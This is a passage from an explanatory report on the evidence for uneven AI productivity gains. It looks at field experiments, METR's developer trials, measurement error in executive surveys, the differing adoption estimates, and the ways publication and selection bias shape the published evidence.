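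The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, but these percentiles rank start-ups by their final revenue, so they don't show whether the firms that were already ahead gained most. If revenue at the 90th percentile was $5,000 in the control group and $12,000 in the other group, the firm earning $12,000 may still have been ordinary at the start. To learn whether early leaders gained more, the researchers would have to sort the start-ups by their performance before the experiment and compare the two groups at each level.

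### Why AI sometimes helps the weak and sometimes the strong

In studies of individual workers, the weaker ones often gain most from AI in single tasks. Rice and Guerrini cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15%, and the less skilled agents benefited most. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who got an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 46%), and the less experienced ones gained more.

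An experiment with small businesses in Kenya suggests that AI may not help weaker companies catch up the way it helps weaker customer-support agents. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food shops. They gave a randomly chosen half access to a WhatsApp business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other half a standard business guide. They then surveyed the owners about their revenue and profits four times over the next two months.

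On average the adviser had no detectable effect. But among owners whose businesses had been below the median beforehand, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those with the guide, while among owners above the median they did about 15% better. The loss for the weaker half is better supported, because the range for the stronger half's gain includes zero. The difference between the two effects is statistically clear. If a weaker owner earns 10,000 shillings a month and a stronger one 40,000, these effects would widen the gap between them from 30,000 to about 37,000.

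The reason weaker owners lost is less certain, and the researchers have changed their explanation. In their 2024 draft, they suggested that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that neither the questions nor the advice seems to account for the difference. Instead, the difference appears to depend on which advice owners chose to act on. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, treats the owner's judgment as the key factor.

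Losses from acting on bad suggestions could reconcile these findings. Suppose an AI tool makes ten suggestions, six good and four bad, and each good one adds 2% to profit. A strong owner already does four of the good things, adopts the other two, rejects the bad ones and gains 4%. A weak owner already does only one of the good things and adopts the other five, but can't tell good from bad and adopts the four bad ones too.

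| Cost of each bad suggestion | Strong owner | Weak owner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because someone catches it at once | +4% | +10% | Narrows |
| 3% of profit | +4% | −2% | Widens |

A weak user has more to learn from the tool but is also worse at spotting its mistakes. In customer support or coding, a mistake often does little harm. An agent can read a suggested reply before sending it, and a program with a faulty line may fail its tests within minutes. A shop owner who follows poor advice on pricing may not find out for months, after losing money. We therefore expect AI to narrow gaps when the task is well defined and someone can check the result quickly, and to widen them when users have to choose what to ask, believe and do.

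No experiment has varied the cost of mistakes while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. It implies that the Kenyan result may not last, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models should make fewer bad suggestions. If the example had one bad suggestion instead of four, and the same six good ones, the weak owner would gain 7%, more than the strong owner's 4%.

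Anand and Idan (2026) suggest in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that the strength that matters may be skill with AI itself. They had 179 students at Texas A&M University study how language models work, randomly assigning them to use either the free version of ChatGPT or any resources except language models. In the exam after three days, the ChatGPT group scored 56% and the others 48%. Students who were better at writing prompts and checking the answers gained significantly more from ChatGPT, but those with higher grades or more prior knowledge didn't.

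If the same is true of companies, the leading adopters may not be the firms that were ahead before. But exam scores are very different from company profits, and the skill measure is unclear. Anand and Idan describe it once as the students' own assessment and elsewhere as something they inferred from behaviour. Twenty students without ChatGPT dropped out, compared with nine who had it, so the groups may no longer have been comparable by the time of the exam.

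Simple measures do seem able to narrow the gap in skill. Anand and Idan gave some of the beginners using ChatGPT a list of topics in a sensible order. They averaged 45%, against 38% for those without the list, and their scores varied less. The students with the weakest AI skills seemed to benefit most, though these results fall just short of statistical significance. Requiring a fourth hour of study a day made no difference. A company that tells its staff which tasks to use AI for, and how to check the results, may help them in the same way.

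AI can therefore narrow the productivity gap between workers inside a company while widening the gap between companies. A call centre's managers choose the task, install the tool and monitor the replies, so weaker agents need little judgment of their own to benefit. But the managers first have to recognise that customer support is a good place to use AI, and a badly run company may choose a worse use or never get round to choosing one.

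### How much a head start can explain

Selection probably explains most of the raw gap between adopters and other companies. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, median revenue divided by median employment is about $775,000 at ChatGPT Enterprise customers and $494,000 at other companies, a gap of 57%. This comparison is rough, because the company with the median revenue need not have the median number of employees. If AI had already raised every customer's productivity by 4%, the European estimate, it would account for about $30,000 of the $281,000 gap, or roughly a tenth. Even that is too high, because the figures are for 2024 and some of the customers adopted later.

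The surveys behind the claim that AI's gains are concentrated rely on managers' own estimates of what AI added, not on comparisons between adopters and other firms. A head start can still affect those estimates if stronger firms really get more from AI, or if their managers credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway.

A firm's existing strength can't by itself explain which firms gain most from AI, because too many firms are strong. Suppose 100 firms use AI and the six that gain most are all among the strongest 25. The other 19 strong firms, about three-quarters of the 25, would still not have large gains.

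The companies that gain most may still have had a rarer kind of head start that company accounts don't show, such as exceptional managers or unusually well-organised data. The Kenyan results support this view, since owners who had performed above the median gained and those below it lost, though a comparison at the median is weak evidence about the top 6%. The start-up experiment is evidence against a head start being the whole explanation, because the firms given the case studies were chosen at random and earned nearly twice as much as the rest.

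Selection therefore probably explains less of the gap between leading adopters and other adopters than of the gap between adopters and non-adopters. If a few weeks of examples can change how much a start-up gets from AI, other firms can learn some of what the leaders know. It is unclear whether established companies can learn it as quickly, because they have more old systems and habits to change than start-ups do.

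## How much of the unevenness comes from the way gains are measured?

The surveys ask managers how much AI has added at their companies, but company records don't show what would have happened without AI, so managers have to estimate. Their estimates will be wrong by varying amounts, and those errors alone can make a few firms look far ahead even when all the firms are identical.

Suppose AI raises productivity by 1.5% at each of 1,000 firms, but each firm reports its gain with a random error. The errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About two-thirds of the reports then fall between a loss of 1.5% and a gain of 4.5%. A firm reports a gain above 5% only if its error exceeds 3.5 points, which happens about 12% of the time. So about 120 firms look like leaders, and the fifth of firms with the highest reported gains account for 76% of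 the net total, even though every firm's true gain is the same.

For any bell curve of reports, the calculation is

top fifth's share = 0.20 + 0.28 × (standard deviation ÷ mean)

The 0.20 is the share a fifth of the firms would hold if all the reports were equal, and the 0.28 comes from the shape of the curve. In the example the standard deviation is twice the mean, so the top fifth's share is 0.20 + (2 × 0.28) = 0.76. If AI improved until every firm gained 5% and the errors stayed the same size, that share would fall to 37%. Surveys could then seem to show gains spreading from the leaders to everyone else, even though all firms had gained equally all along.

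The example's numbers are close to real ones. *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that finance executives' direct estimates of AI's effect on output per worker averaged 1.8% for 2025, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. But the estimates don't form a bell curve. At most a tenth of the executives reported a loss, compared with 31% of firms in the example, and at least half reported no gain.

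Executives may be reluctant to report that a project they approved did harm. If every firm in the example with a negative estimate reported "no change" instead, the top fifth's share would fall from 76% to 54%, and the average reported gain would rise to 2.1%, above the true 1.5%.

None of this shows that PwC's 74% is noise. PwC's chart ranks companies by "AI fitness", which is based on different answers from the gain score, and the average gain score rises with each fifth from the least fit to the fittest. If the differences in gains were purely random error, all five groups would have about the same average, because companies that overstated their gains would be no more likely to rank high on fitness. So either fitter companies really gain more, or executives who are enthusiastic about AI rate their companies too highly on both, which is also measurement error but harder to detect.

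### Do the same companies lead twice?

McKinsey's high performers made up about 6% of respondents in both 2025 and 2026. The stable share is little evidence that their lead is real, because random error would also produce about the same share each year, but made up of different companies. Researchers could test this by surveying the same companies twice and checking whether the same ones lead.

The table shows what they should find if reports have the same average and spread as in the example but some of the spread comes from real, lasting differences between firms. The correlation between a firm's two reports is zero if all the spread is error and one if all of it is real.

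| Correlation between a firm's two reports | Firms reporting over 5% that do so again | True share of gains held by the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 76% |

Even if only about a third of the leaders lead again, the real gains are still heavily concentrated. The concentration disappears only if measurement error accounts for nearly all the spread, so error alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

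The test can mislead in both directions. An optimistic executive will probably be optimistic again next year, so an exaggeration can look like a lasting lead. Asking a second person at each firm would help reduce this error. The test can also miss a real leader, because a firm may gain 10% from AI once and nothing the year after. Several teams could run the test already, because the two academic surveys draw on panels in which many of the same executives answer questions repeatedly.

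Baslandze and colleagues checked how well their respondents know their own businesses by comparing forecasts of sales, prices, unit costs and wages with what the same firms later reported. The forecasts were close to the later reports when averaged by industry. The sales forecasts also tracked national sales, except that they missed the strong recovery of 2021.

This is good evidence about the average but provides little information about the leaders. Averaging across an industry cancels out the individual errors that would make some firms look like leaders when they aren't. An executive can also know that sales grew 6% and have little idea how much of that came from AI.

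A better test would use company accounts to compare the firms that claim large gains with others in the same industry. Suppose growth in sales per employee varies between firms by a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to AI. Chance alone would then typically produce a difference of about two points between McKinsey's 92 high performers and its 1,429 other AI users. A 10-point lead would stand out clearly, but a 3-point lead might not. The test would also have to allow for any advantage the leaders had before they used AI.

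### Answer bands and cut-offs

Executives usually choose from a list of ranges, so small gains can go unrecorded. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the best option for a firm that gained 0.8% is "little to no change", because the next range is "1 to 5%". The researchers count that answer as zero.

Small gains at most firms would raise the average considerably. Yotzov and colleagues found an average gain of 0.29%, counting the 89% of firms that reported no effect as zero. If each of those firms had gained 0.3%, too little for anyone to notice, the average would be 0.56%, and the other 11% would account for about half of the gains instead of all of them.

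Calculating the gain by subtracting the employment answer from the revenue answer makes the problem worse. If AI raised a company's revenue by 0.9% and cut its staff by 0.9%, revenue per employee would rise by about 1.8%. But its executive would answer "little to no change" to both questions, so the implied gain would be zero. This may explain part of the gap between the 1.8% gain that finance executives reported directly and the 0.6% implied by their answers on revenue and employment.

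The form of the question also changes how concentrated the gains look. When Baslandze and colleagues asked finance executives directly about output per worker, at least a quarter reported a gain. For the same executives and the same year, the gain calculated from revenue and employment was above zero at no more than a quarter of their firms.

A cut-off based on share of profit can sort firms by their profit margins rather than their gains from AI. McKinsey's threshold for high performers, 5% of operating profit coming from AI, equals 0.5% of revenue at a company with a 10% profit margin but 1.5% at a company with a 30% margin. If AI adds 1% of revenue at both, the low-margin company passes, with 10% of its profit coming from AI, and the high-margin one fails, with 3.3%. A company can also pass because its profit fell. A saving worth 0.4% of revenue is 4% of profit when the margin is 10%,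 and 8% when the margin falls to 5%.

Reporting errors around a cut-off also tend to inflate a small group. Suppose only 20 firms in 1,000 are true leaders and all 20 report this correctly, but 4% of the other 980 wrongly report that they are leaders too. That adds 39 false leaders, so 59 firms, or about 6%, would call themselves leaders, and two-thirds of them would be mistaken. McKinsey's respondents also had to call AI's value "significant", which probably excludes some careless answers, but an error rate as low as 4% would still be enough to produce the published share.

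### What sales figures leave out

Most of the average gains in the surveys are based on sales, which don't include gains that go to customers. For example, a translation agency's ten staff might translate 1,000 documents a month at $100 each, for monthly revenue of $100,000. With AI they translate 1,200, but rival agencies have the same tool, so the price falls to $85 and monthly revenue is $102,000. Output per worker has risen 20%, while revenue per worker has risen only 2%. Official statistics correct for falling prices, but an executive thinking about last year's sales probably doesn't.

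An agency with no close rivals could keep charging $100 and report the full 20%, if its customers wanted the extra translations. A survey would class this second agency as a leader and the first as a laggard, though both use AI equally well. Measuring gains by sales therefore makes them look concentrated in firms with little competition, even where AI has helped all firms equally.

Better quality is even harder to measure. If the agency used AI to halve the mistakes in its translations but kept its prices the same, its revenue wouldn't change until customers noticed and sent it more work. Time spent learning a new tool also goes unrecorded, which partly explains the productivity J-curve. These omissions mostly hide gains, so the typical firm's gain looks too small. They exaggerate the unevenness only if they hide more at ordinary firms than at the leaders, which seems likely for prices but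 is uncertain for quality and learning.

### How well people judge their own speed

Executives rely partly on what staff tell them, and staff can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers working on their own open-source projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to make them faster.

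Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, however, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

METR's trial is strong evidence that people can report saving time when they actually lost it, but it bears more on the average gain than on its unevenness. If every company's staff overestimated their speed by the same amount, the average would be too high but the gaps between companies would be correct. Overestimates make some companies look like false leaders only when they are larger at those companies than at others, and the trial had too few people to measure that difference.

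Researchers also can't simply subtract 39 points from today's estimates. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), while the new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

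METR's study was hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

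A hypothetical example shows how much the missing tasks could matter. A developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% of the time overall. If the developer keeps 30 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, AI speeds up ten of the remaining 70, and the measured saving is only 7%.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, and that it is missing the most active AI users in particular. Those users are the most likely to work at leading adopters. So self-reports probably exaggerate the gains at the top, while trials of this kind probably understate them by leaving out the people who have them.

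The trial does contain some evidence that gains differ between people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%. Because this is the highest of 57 estimates, it may be partly due to luck, so the real differences within this group may be smaller. But the group excludes people who refused to work without AI, and their gains could be much larger.

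Even a perfect measure of speed could misstate the gain. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten has saved nine hours only if she would have built it anyway. Otherwise she has gained a dashboard, which may be worth much less than nine hours of her time. For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and tried to measure how much more value they were creating with AI rather than how much faster they worked.

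METR has since tried to get round the refusals by giving everyone AI. In the pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because no group worked without AI, the pilot could measure the gain from a better model but not the total gain from AI.

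The pilot covered a single programming task, which is probably close to the best case for a new model. Even so, it points to a weakness in surveys that ask only whether a company uses AI. Two equally well-run software companies could report very different gains because one had paid for a newer model, and the survey would not record which model each one used.

### Why estimates of adoption disagree

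The share of adopters that gain from AI depends on how adopters are counted. In the four-country survey, 69% of firms used AI and 11% of all firms saw some effect on productivity, so about one AI user in six saw an effect. It would be easy to mistakenly divide the same 11% by the Census Bureau's adoption rate of 18%, which would give three in five and make the gains no longer look concentrated. The two surveys define a user differently, so their figures can't be combined this way.

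Four estimates of US AI adoption from November and December 2025 range from 18% to 78%. Three come from a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The fourth comes from *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, which the payments company Ramp based on its own records.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
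| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Ramp | Ramp's business customers that paid for an AI product that month | 46.6% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

Some of the range comes from counting firms in one case and workers in another. According to Allen's figures, companies with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of those companies used AI and no others did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% counted by firms and 56% counted by workers.

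Allen thinks these differences in what the surveys count and which firms they sample are probably the biggest reason for the range. But weighting the Census Bureau's rate by number of employees brings it to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between its estimate and the Survey of Business Uncertainty's. Much of the rest must come from whom the surveys ask and how. The Survey of Business Uncertainty goes to senior executives, who may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, but may also feel some pressure to say they use it. About one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI, but even if all of them worked at firms that did, the Census rate would be below 30%.

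Ramp measures AI adoption using payments instead of survey answers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that this misses free tools and AI features built into other software, and doesn't measure how heavily a company uses what it buys. A subscription that nobody uses counts as adoption. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of US businesses, which probably explains most of the gap between its 46.6% and the Census Bureau's 18%. McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten is higher still, partly because its respondents work at much larger organisations.

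### What happened when the Census Bureau changed its question

Ramp was right that the Census Bureau's old question, which asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", missed many users. In interviews about the question, some respondents answered no at first but turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or managing projects. Since November 2025 the question has covered any business function.

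Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, puts the adoption rate at 3.7% in September 2023, about 10% in late 2025 and about 18% after the wording changed. According to Allen, adoption rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, so the new wording added about twice as many points as a year of actual growth.

The new wording also changed how uneven adoption looked. Allen's figures imply that about 23% of professional-services firms and 5% of manufacturers used AI under the old question, compared with about 33% and 12% under the new one. Professional services therefore went from nearly five times the manufacturers' rate to less than three times. The gap between large and small firms widened. In September 2025, about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI, roughly a quarter above the rate for all firms. By February 2026, about 30% did, roughly two-thirds above the rate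 for all firms.

The Census Bureau has since changed the question again, to comply with an executive order. President Trump signed the order, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence", in September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead, though some still use the old term. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new question, which since 19 October has asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

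The order changed the survey, but there is little sign so far that it changed the results. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the health-care consultancy Kent Applied, lists the national rate for each round. The rate was 24.6% in the last round with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new. It had been rising by about half a point per round since July, so the two new results are between half a point and a point below the trend. But the rate fell by 1.4 points between two rounds in early 2026, when the question stayed the same, so a shortfall of this size could easily be chance.

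The change in the question's examples may also be masking a small effect. The new question lists forecasting, pricing and generative tools for marketing, among others, whereas the old one listed technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition. The more familiar examples might prompt some businesses to answer yes, while the unfamiliar name leads others to answer no.

The Bureau could check this because it surveys each firm every 12 weeks, four or five times in all. It could count the firms that reported using AI in July but not "SI" in October, and compare that number with how many firms usually switch from yes to no between rounds.

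## Who reports gains, and who stays silent?

Companies choose what to tell the public about AI, and those with good news have more reason to talk. Suppose that of 1,000 firms using AI, 50 have large gains and 950 have none. If 60% of the firms with gains publish a success story, that makes 30 stories. If 5% of the firms without gains also publish one, perhaps because a pilot went well and nobody checked the accounts, that makes about 48 more. About 39% of the stories then come from firms with large gains, although only 5% of all the firms had them.

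Readers who see only the published stories will wrongly think large gains are common. If they learn how many firms published nothing and assume those firms failed, they will wrongly attribute all the gains to the 78 or so firms that published, when 20 of the 50 real successes are among the silent firms.

The general rule is

odds that a story is true = odds that a firm gained × (share of gainers that publish ÷ share of others that publish)

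In the example, the odds that a firm gained are 1 to 19. Gainers are 12 times as likely to publish, so the odds that a story is true are 12 to 19. If both groups became half as likely to publish, there would be half as many stories, but the same proportion would be true.

Confidential surveys remove much of the temptation to boast, but firms still choose whether to answer. If McKinsey's high performers were twice as likely to respond as other AI users, their true share would be about 3%, not the reported 6%. The four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues is less prone to this problem because its panel members regularly answer questions about sales and hiring, whatever they think of AI.

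### Vendors and consultants

An AI vendor chooses which customers to feature in its case studies. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers and its product does nothing, but the customers' growth in sales per employee varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The ten fastest-growing customers will beat the average by about 27 points. The vendor could publish accurate figures for those ten even though its product contributed nothing to their growth.

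Usage records are harder to cherry-pick, since a vendor can count what all its customers do. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) draws partly on aggregated records from its business customers, who number more than a million. But these records don't include the customers' profits, so OpenAI needs other evidence of gains.

Consultants have a different interest. Nobody would buy their advice if every company gained from AI just by subscribing, or if no company gained at all. The most convenient finding for them is that a few companies gain a great deal by doing something the others could learn. McKinsey and PwC both report results of this kind, as does the advisory firm ISG, in a milder form. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that 31% of priority AI uses were in full production, double the 2024 share, but only one initiative in four was achieving the return on growth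 that the company had expected.

The consultants may well be right that few firms have gained, since Yotzov and colleagues, who don't sell advice, also found gains in only a small minority. The consultants' commercial interest is more of a concern for the explanation that redesigning work sets the leaders apart, because much of the evidence for it comes from firms that sell redesign. The start-up experiment, which gave randomly chosen firms case studies on organising work around AI, supports that explanation better than any number of consultants' surveys.

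### What executives tell investors

Sounding optimistic about AI on an earnings call can help a listed company's share price. *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025), a Financial Times analysis republished by the Irish Times, reports that 374 S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on their calls over 12 months. The Financial Times classed 87% of the calls as wholly positive about AI.

The same companies were more guarded in their annual filings, where US law requires them to disclose risks. In 2024, more than half of the S&P 500 mentioned cybersecurity as a risk of AI. The disclosure requirement explains some of this contrast, but the filings were also vague about benefits. Coca-Cola's executives were excited about AI on a call in February 2025, yet the company's main use of it was to make a television commercial. Several of the clearest benefits went to companies supplying the data-centre boom,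 such as the equipment maker Caterpillar, rather than to users of AI.

Rogelberg's Fortune article *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (2026) compares the 374 companies with the nearly 90% of firms in the four-country survey that reported no effect. The two findings are compatible, because a company can be enthusiastic about AI before it has gained anything. For *AI and Productivity* (2026), economists at the St. Louis Fed used a language model to classify each sentence about productivity in about 490,000 earnings call transcripts from 2000 to 2025. About 95% of the sentences that also mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others. Executives described productivity as rising in 95% of the AI sentences and 75% of the others.

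By the end of 2025, about 15% of sentences about productivity mentioned AI. If 5% of those were about the present or past, fewer than one productivity sentence in 100 described an AI gain that had already begun. Even that estimate may be too high, because the economists used a small model to classify the sentences. If it mistook 3% of forecasts for reports of past gains, more than half of the supposed reports would be errors.

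Morgan Stanley found that a quarter of S&P 500 companies mentioned at least one quantifiable effect of AI in the first three months of 2026, up from 13% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026). Some of that rise probably reflects real progress, but the share would also rise if companies tried more projects, even if none of the projects worked. If a useless project has a 5% chance of appearing to work, a company running ten of them has a 40% chance of at least one apparent success, and a company running twenty has a 64% chance.

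US regulators have punished some false claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 for misleading statements about their use of AI. An investigator can check whether a firm has the technology it advertises. Proving that AI did not raise a firm's productivity by 15% is much harder, because the claim depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Companies face even less legal risk when they make forecasts, because US law protects them from many private lawsuits over statements about the future if they label those statements as forward-looking and add suitable warnings.

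### The claim that 95% of organisations got nothing

People also have reasons to publicise failure, and the best-known failure statistic is weaker evidence than most of the success stories. According to Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail sent many technology shares sharply lower in August 2025. The claim came from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. NANDA, a project begun at the MIT Media Lab, develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another.

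Between January and June 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects for their report. The Fortune (2025) article that made the report famous instead cited 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Neither set of figures comes from a random sample of organisations.

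The 95% includes every organisation outside the 5% that had put a custom or task-specific AI tool into production. But only 60% had investigated such a tool and only 20% had run a pilot, so most of the organisations counted as failures had never run one. Of those that did, a quarter put a tool into production. By comparison, nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

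Challapally and colleagues counted a custom tool as a success if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool with a small positive return could fail. Elsewhere they used a different test, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, which required deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets and a return measured six months after the pilot. In a list of limitations quoted in Christopher S. Penn's *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (2025), they warn that six months may be too short and may understate success.

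Kevin Werbach, a professor at Wharton, went through MIT NANDA's report several times without finding support for its 95% failure rate. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, a critique by the technology analyst R. Scott Raynovich, includes his comments. Werbach pointed out that "unsuccessful" didn't mean "zero returns", and said NANDA should release its data or retract the report. Raynovich (2025) adds that his own firm has collected more than 130 case studies of companies that cite explicit gains, which he thinks rules out a 95% failure rate. But even at that rate, there would be 500 successes if 10,000 large companies had tried AI. Raynovich concedes that his collection is biased because he looks for successes.

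The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) makes the strongest case against the headline. He argues that the report's results point in roughly the opposite direction, since a quarter of pilots met a demanding standard using the weaker AI models of 2024. His arithmetic is right, but his quarter comes from the same few companies as the 95%. If the percentages refer to the 52 interviews, as he assumes, about three organisations succeeded out of about ten that ran pilots. Even with a random sample, the true success rate could then be anywhere from about 7% to 65% among pilots, and from about 1% to 16% among all organisations. Wiblin himself concludes that the study isn't good enough to teach us anything new about AI.

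Challapally and colleagues had called their findings preliminary and the deployment figures "directionally accurate". MIT's press office later described the report as unpublished and not peer-reviewed. Neither statement provides the missing evidence for "zero return".

The four authors' incentives resemble those of the consultants. Wiblin notes that all four work on AI agents, and they recommend tools that learn and remember, naming NANDA's own framework as part of the solution. Lyzr (2025), which sells AI agents, also put the 95% figure in its playbook, and Sista AI cites it beside an offer of advisory services.

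MIT's name also lent credibility to a widely discussed paper by a doctoral student, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, that reported large gains for materials scientists who used AI. According to The Decoder, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The paper had not been peer reviewed either.

The 95% is the share of organisations without a successful custom tool, and it is only coincidentally close to the 89% of firms in the four-country survey that saw no effect on productivity. The 89% comes from executives' answers about sales per employee, so it is better evidence that most firms have gained little so far.

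### Gains that companies and employees keep quiet

Some companies have good reasons to hide real gains. A law firm that bills by the hour and uses AI to cut a contract review from ten hours to six may not want to tell its clients, who would ask for a 40% discount. A manufacturer may not want rivals to copy how it uses AI. Job cuts are awkward to discuss too. Challapally and colleagues found executives hesitant to reveal the scale of layoffs caused by AI, which they put at 5–20% of customer-support and administrative processing work at the companies that had made the most progress.

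Secrecy also makes the published stories less reliable. In the example of 1,000 firms, suppose secrecy means that only 10% of the 50 successful ones publish, while 5% of the other 950 still do. Then only about five of the 52 or 53 stories are true, and 45 of the 50 real successes go unreported.

Nobody has measured how common this kind of silence is. But such silence can't easily explain why so few executives report gains in confidential surveys, where competitors won't learn which firm gave which answer. Executives who distrust the confidentiality might still hold back, but if most firms had gained, it seems unlikely that enough executives would hide it for 89% to report no effect.

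Employees can hide their use of AI from the executives who answer the surveys. MIT NANDA found that workers at more than 90% of the companies it surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. The first figure is the share of companies where workers reported such use, and a company may count with very few users. The written summary of Wiblin's episode misreports it as "over 90% of staff". The gap between the two figures doesn't show how much use is hidden, since some employers know about the personal accounts and don't mind.

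Suppose 30 people in an office of 100 secretly use a chatbot, and each saves three hours in a forty-hour week. That is 90 of the office's 4,000 hours, or about 2%. If they spend those hours on their own affairs, the office produces no more than before, and an executive who reports no gain is right. If they do extra work instead, output rises, but the executive will probably credit a new manager or a good sales campaign. The surveys then miss the gain, and the company may look like a laggard when it isn't.

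Executives can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much their employees use AI. Challapally told the Financial Times that executives often described an internal AI tool as very successful, but "when we spoke to employees we found zero usage". Such a company might present itself as a leading adopter while a rival that had bought nothing was getting more from its employees' personal AI accounts. We don't know how often either mistake happens, but together they would make official adoption and reported success poor guides to where AI is helping.

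### Whether published experiments share the bias

Researchers and journals may also prefer to publish good news, and this bias is easiest to detect in small experiments. With 20 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.6 standard deviations. With 200, the threshold is about 0.2. If the true effect is 0.3, a small experiment will reach significance only when chance roughly doubles the measured effect. If the experiments that miss significance stay unpublished, the published small experiments will show larger effects than the big ones. Statisticians check for this pattern with Egger's test.

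In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers that compared people working with generative AI to people working alone. On average, people with AI did better by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user ahead of about 70% of people without it. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

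A second method, trim-and-fill, gave a different answer. It uses lopsidedness in the results to estimate how many unflattering studies are missing, then adds them back, and in this case it added none. Vaccaro and colleagues say this doesn't fully resolve the concern, and they left out unpublished work, so their data can't show what the journals rejected.

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, found the same combination in 14 studies of programmers' productivity, eight of them preprints. Egger's test showed clear asymmetry, but trim-and-fill added no studies. The researchers suggest that the results differ because AI actually helps more in some settings. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The company and open-source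 averages did not differ reliably from zero.

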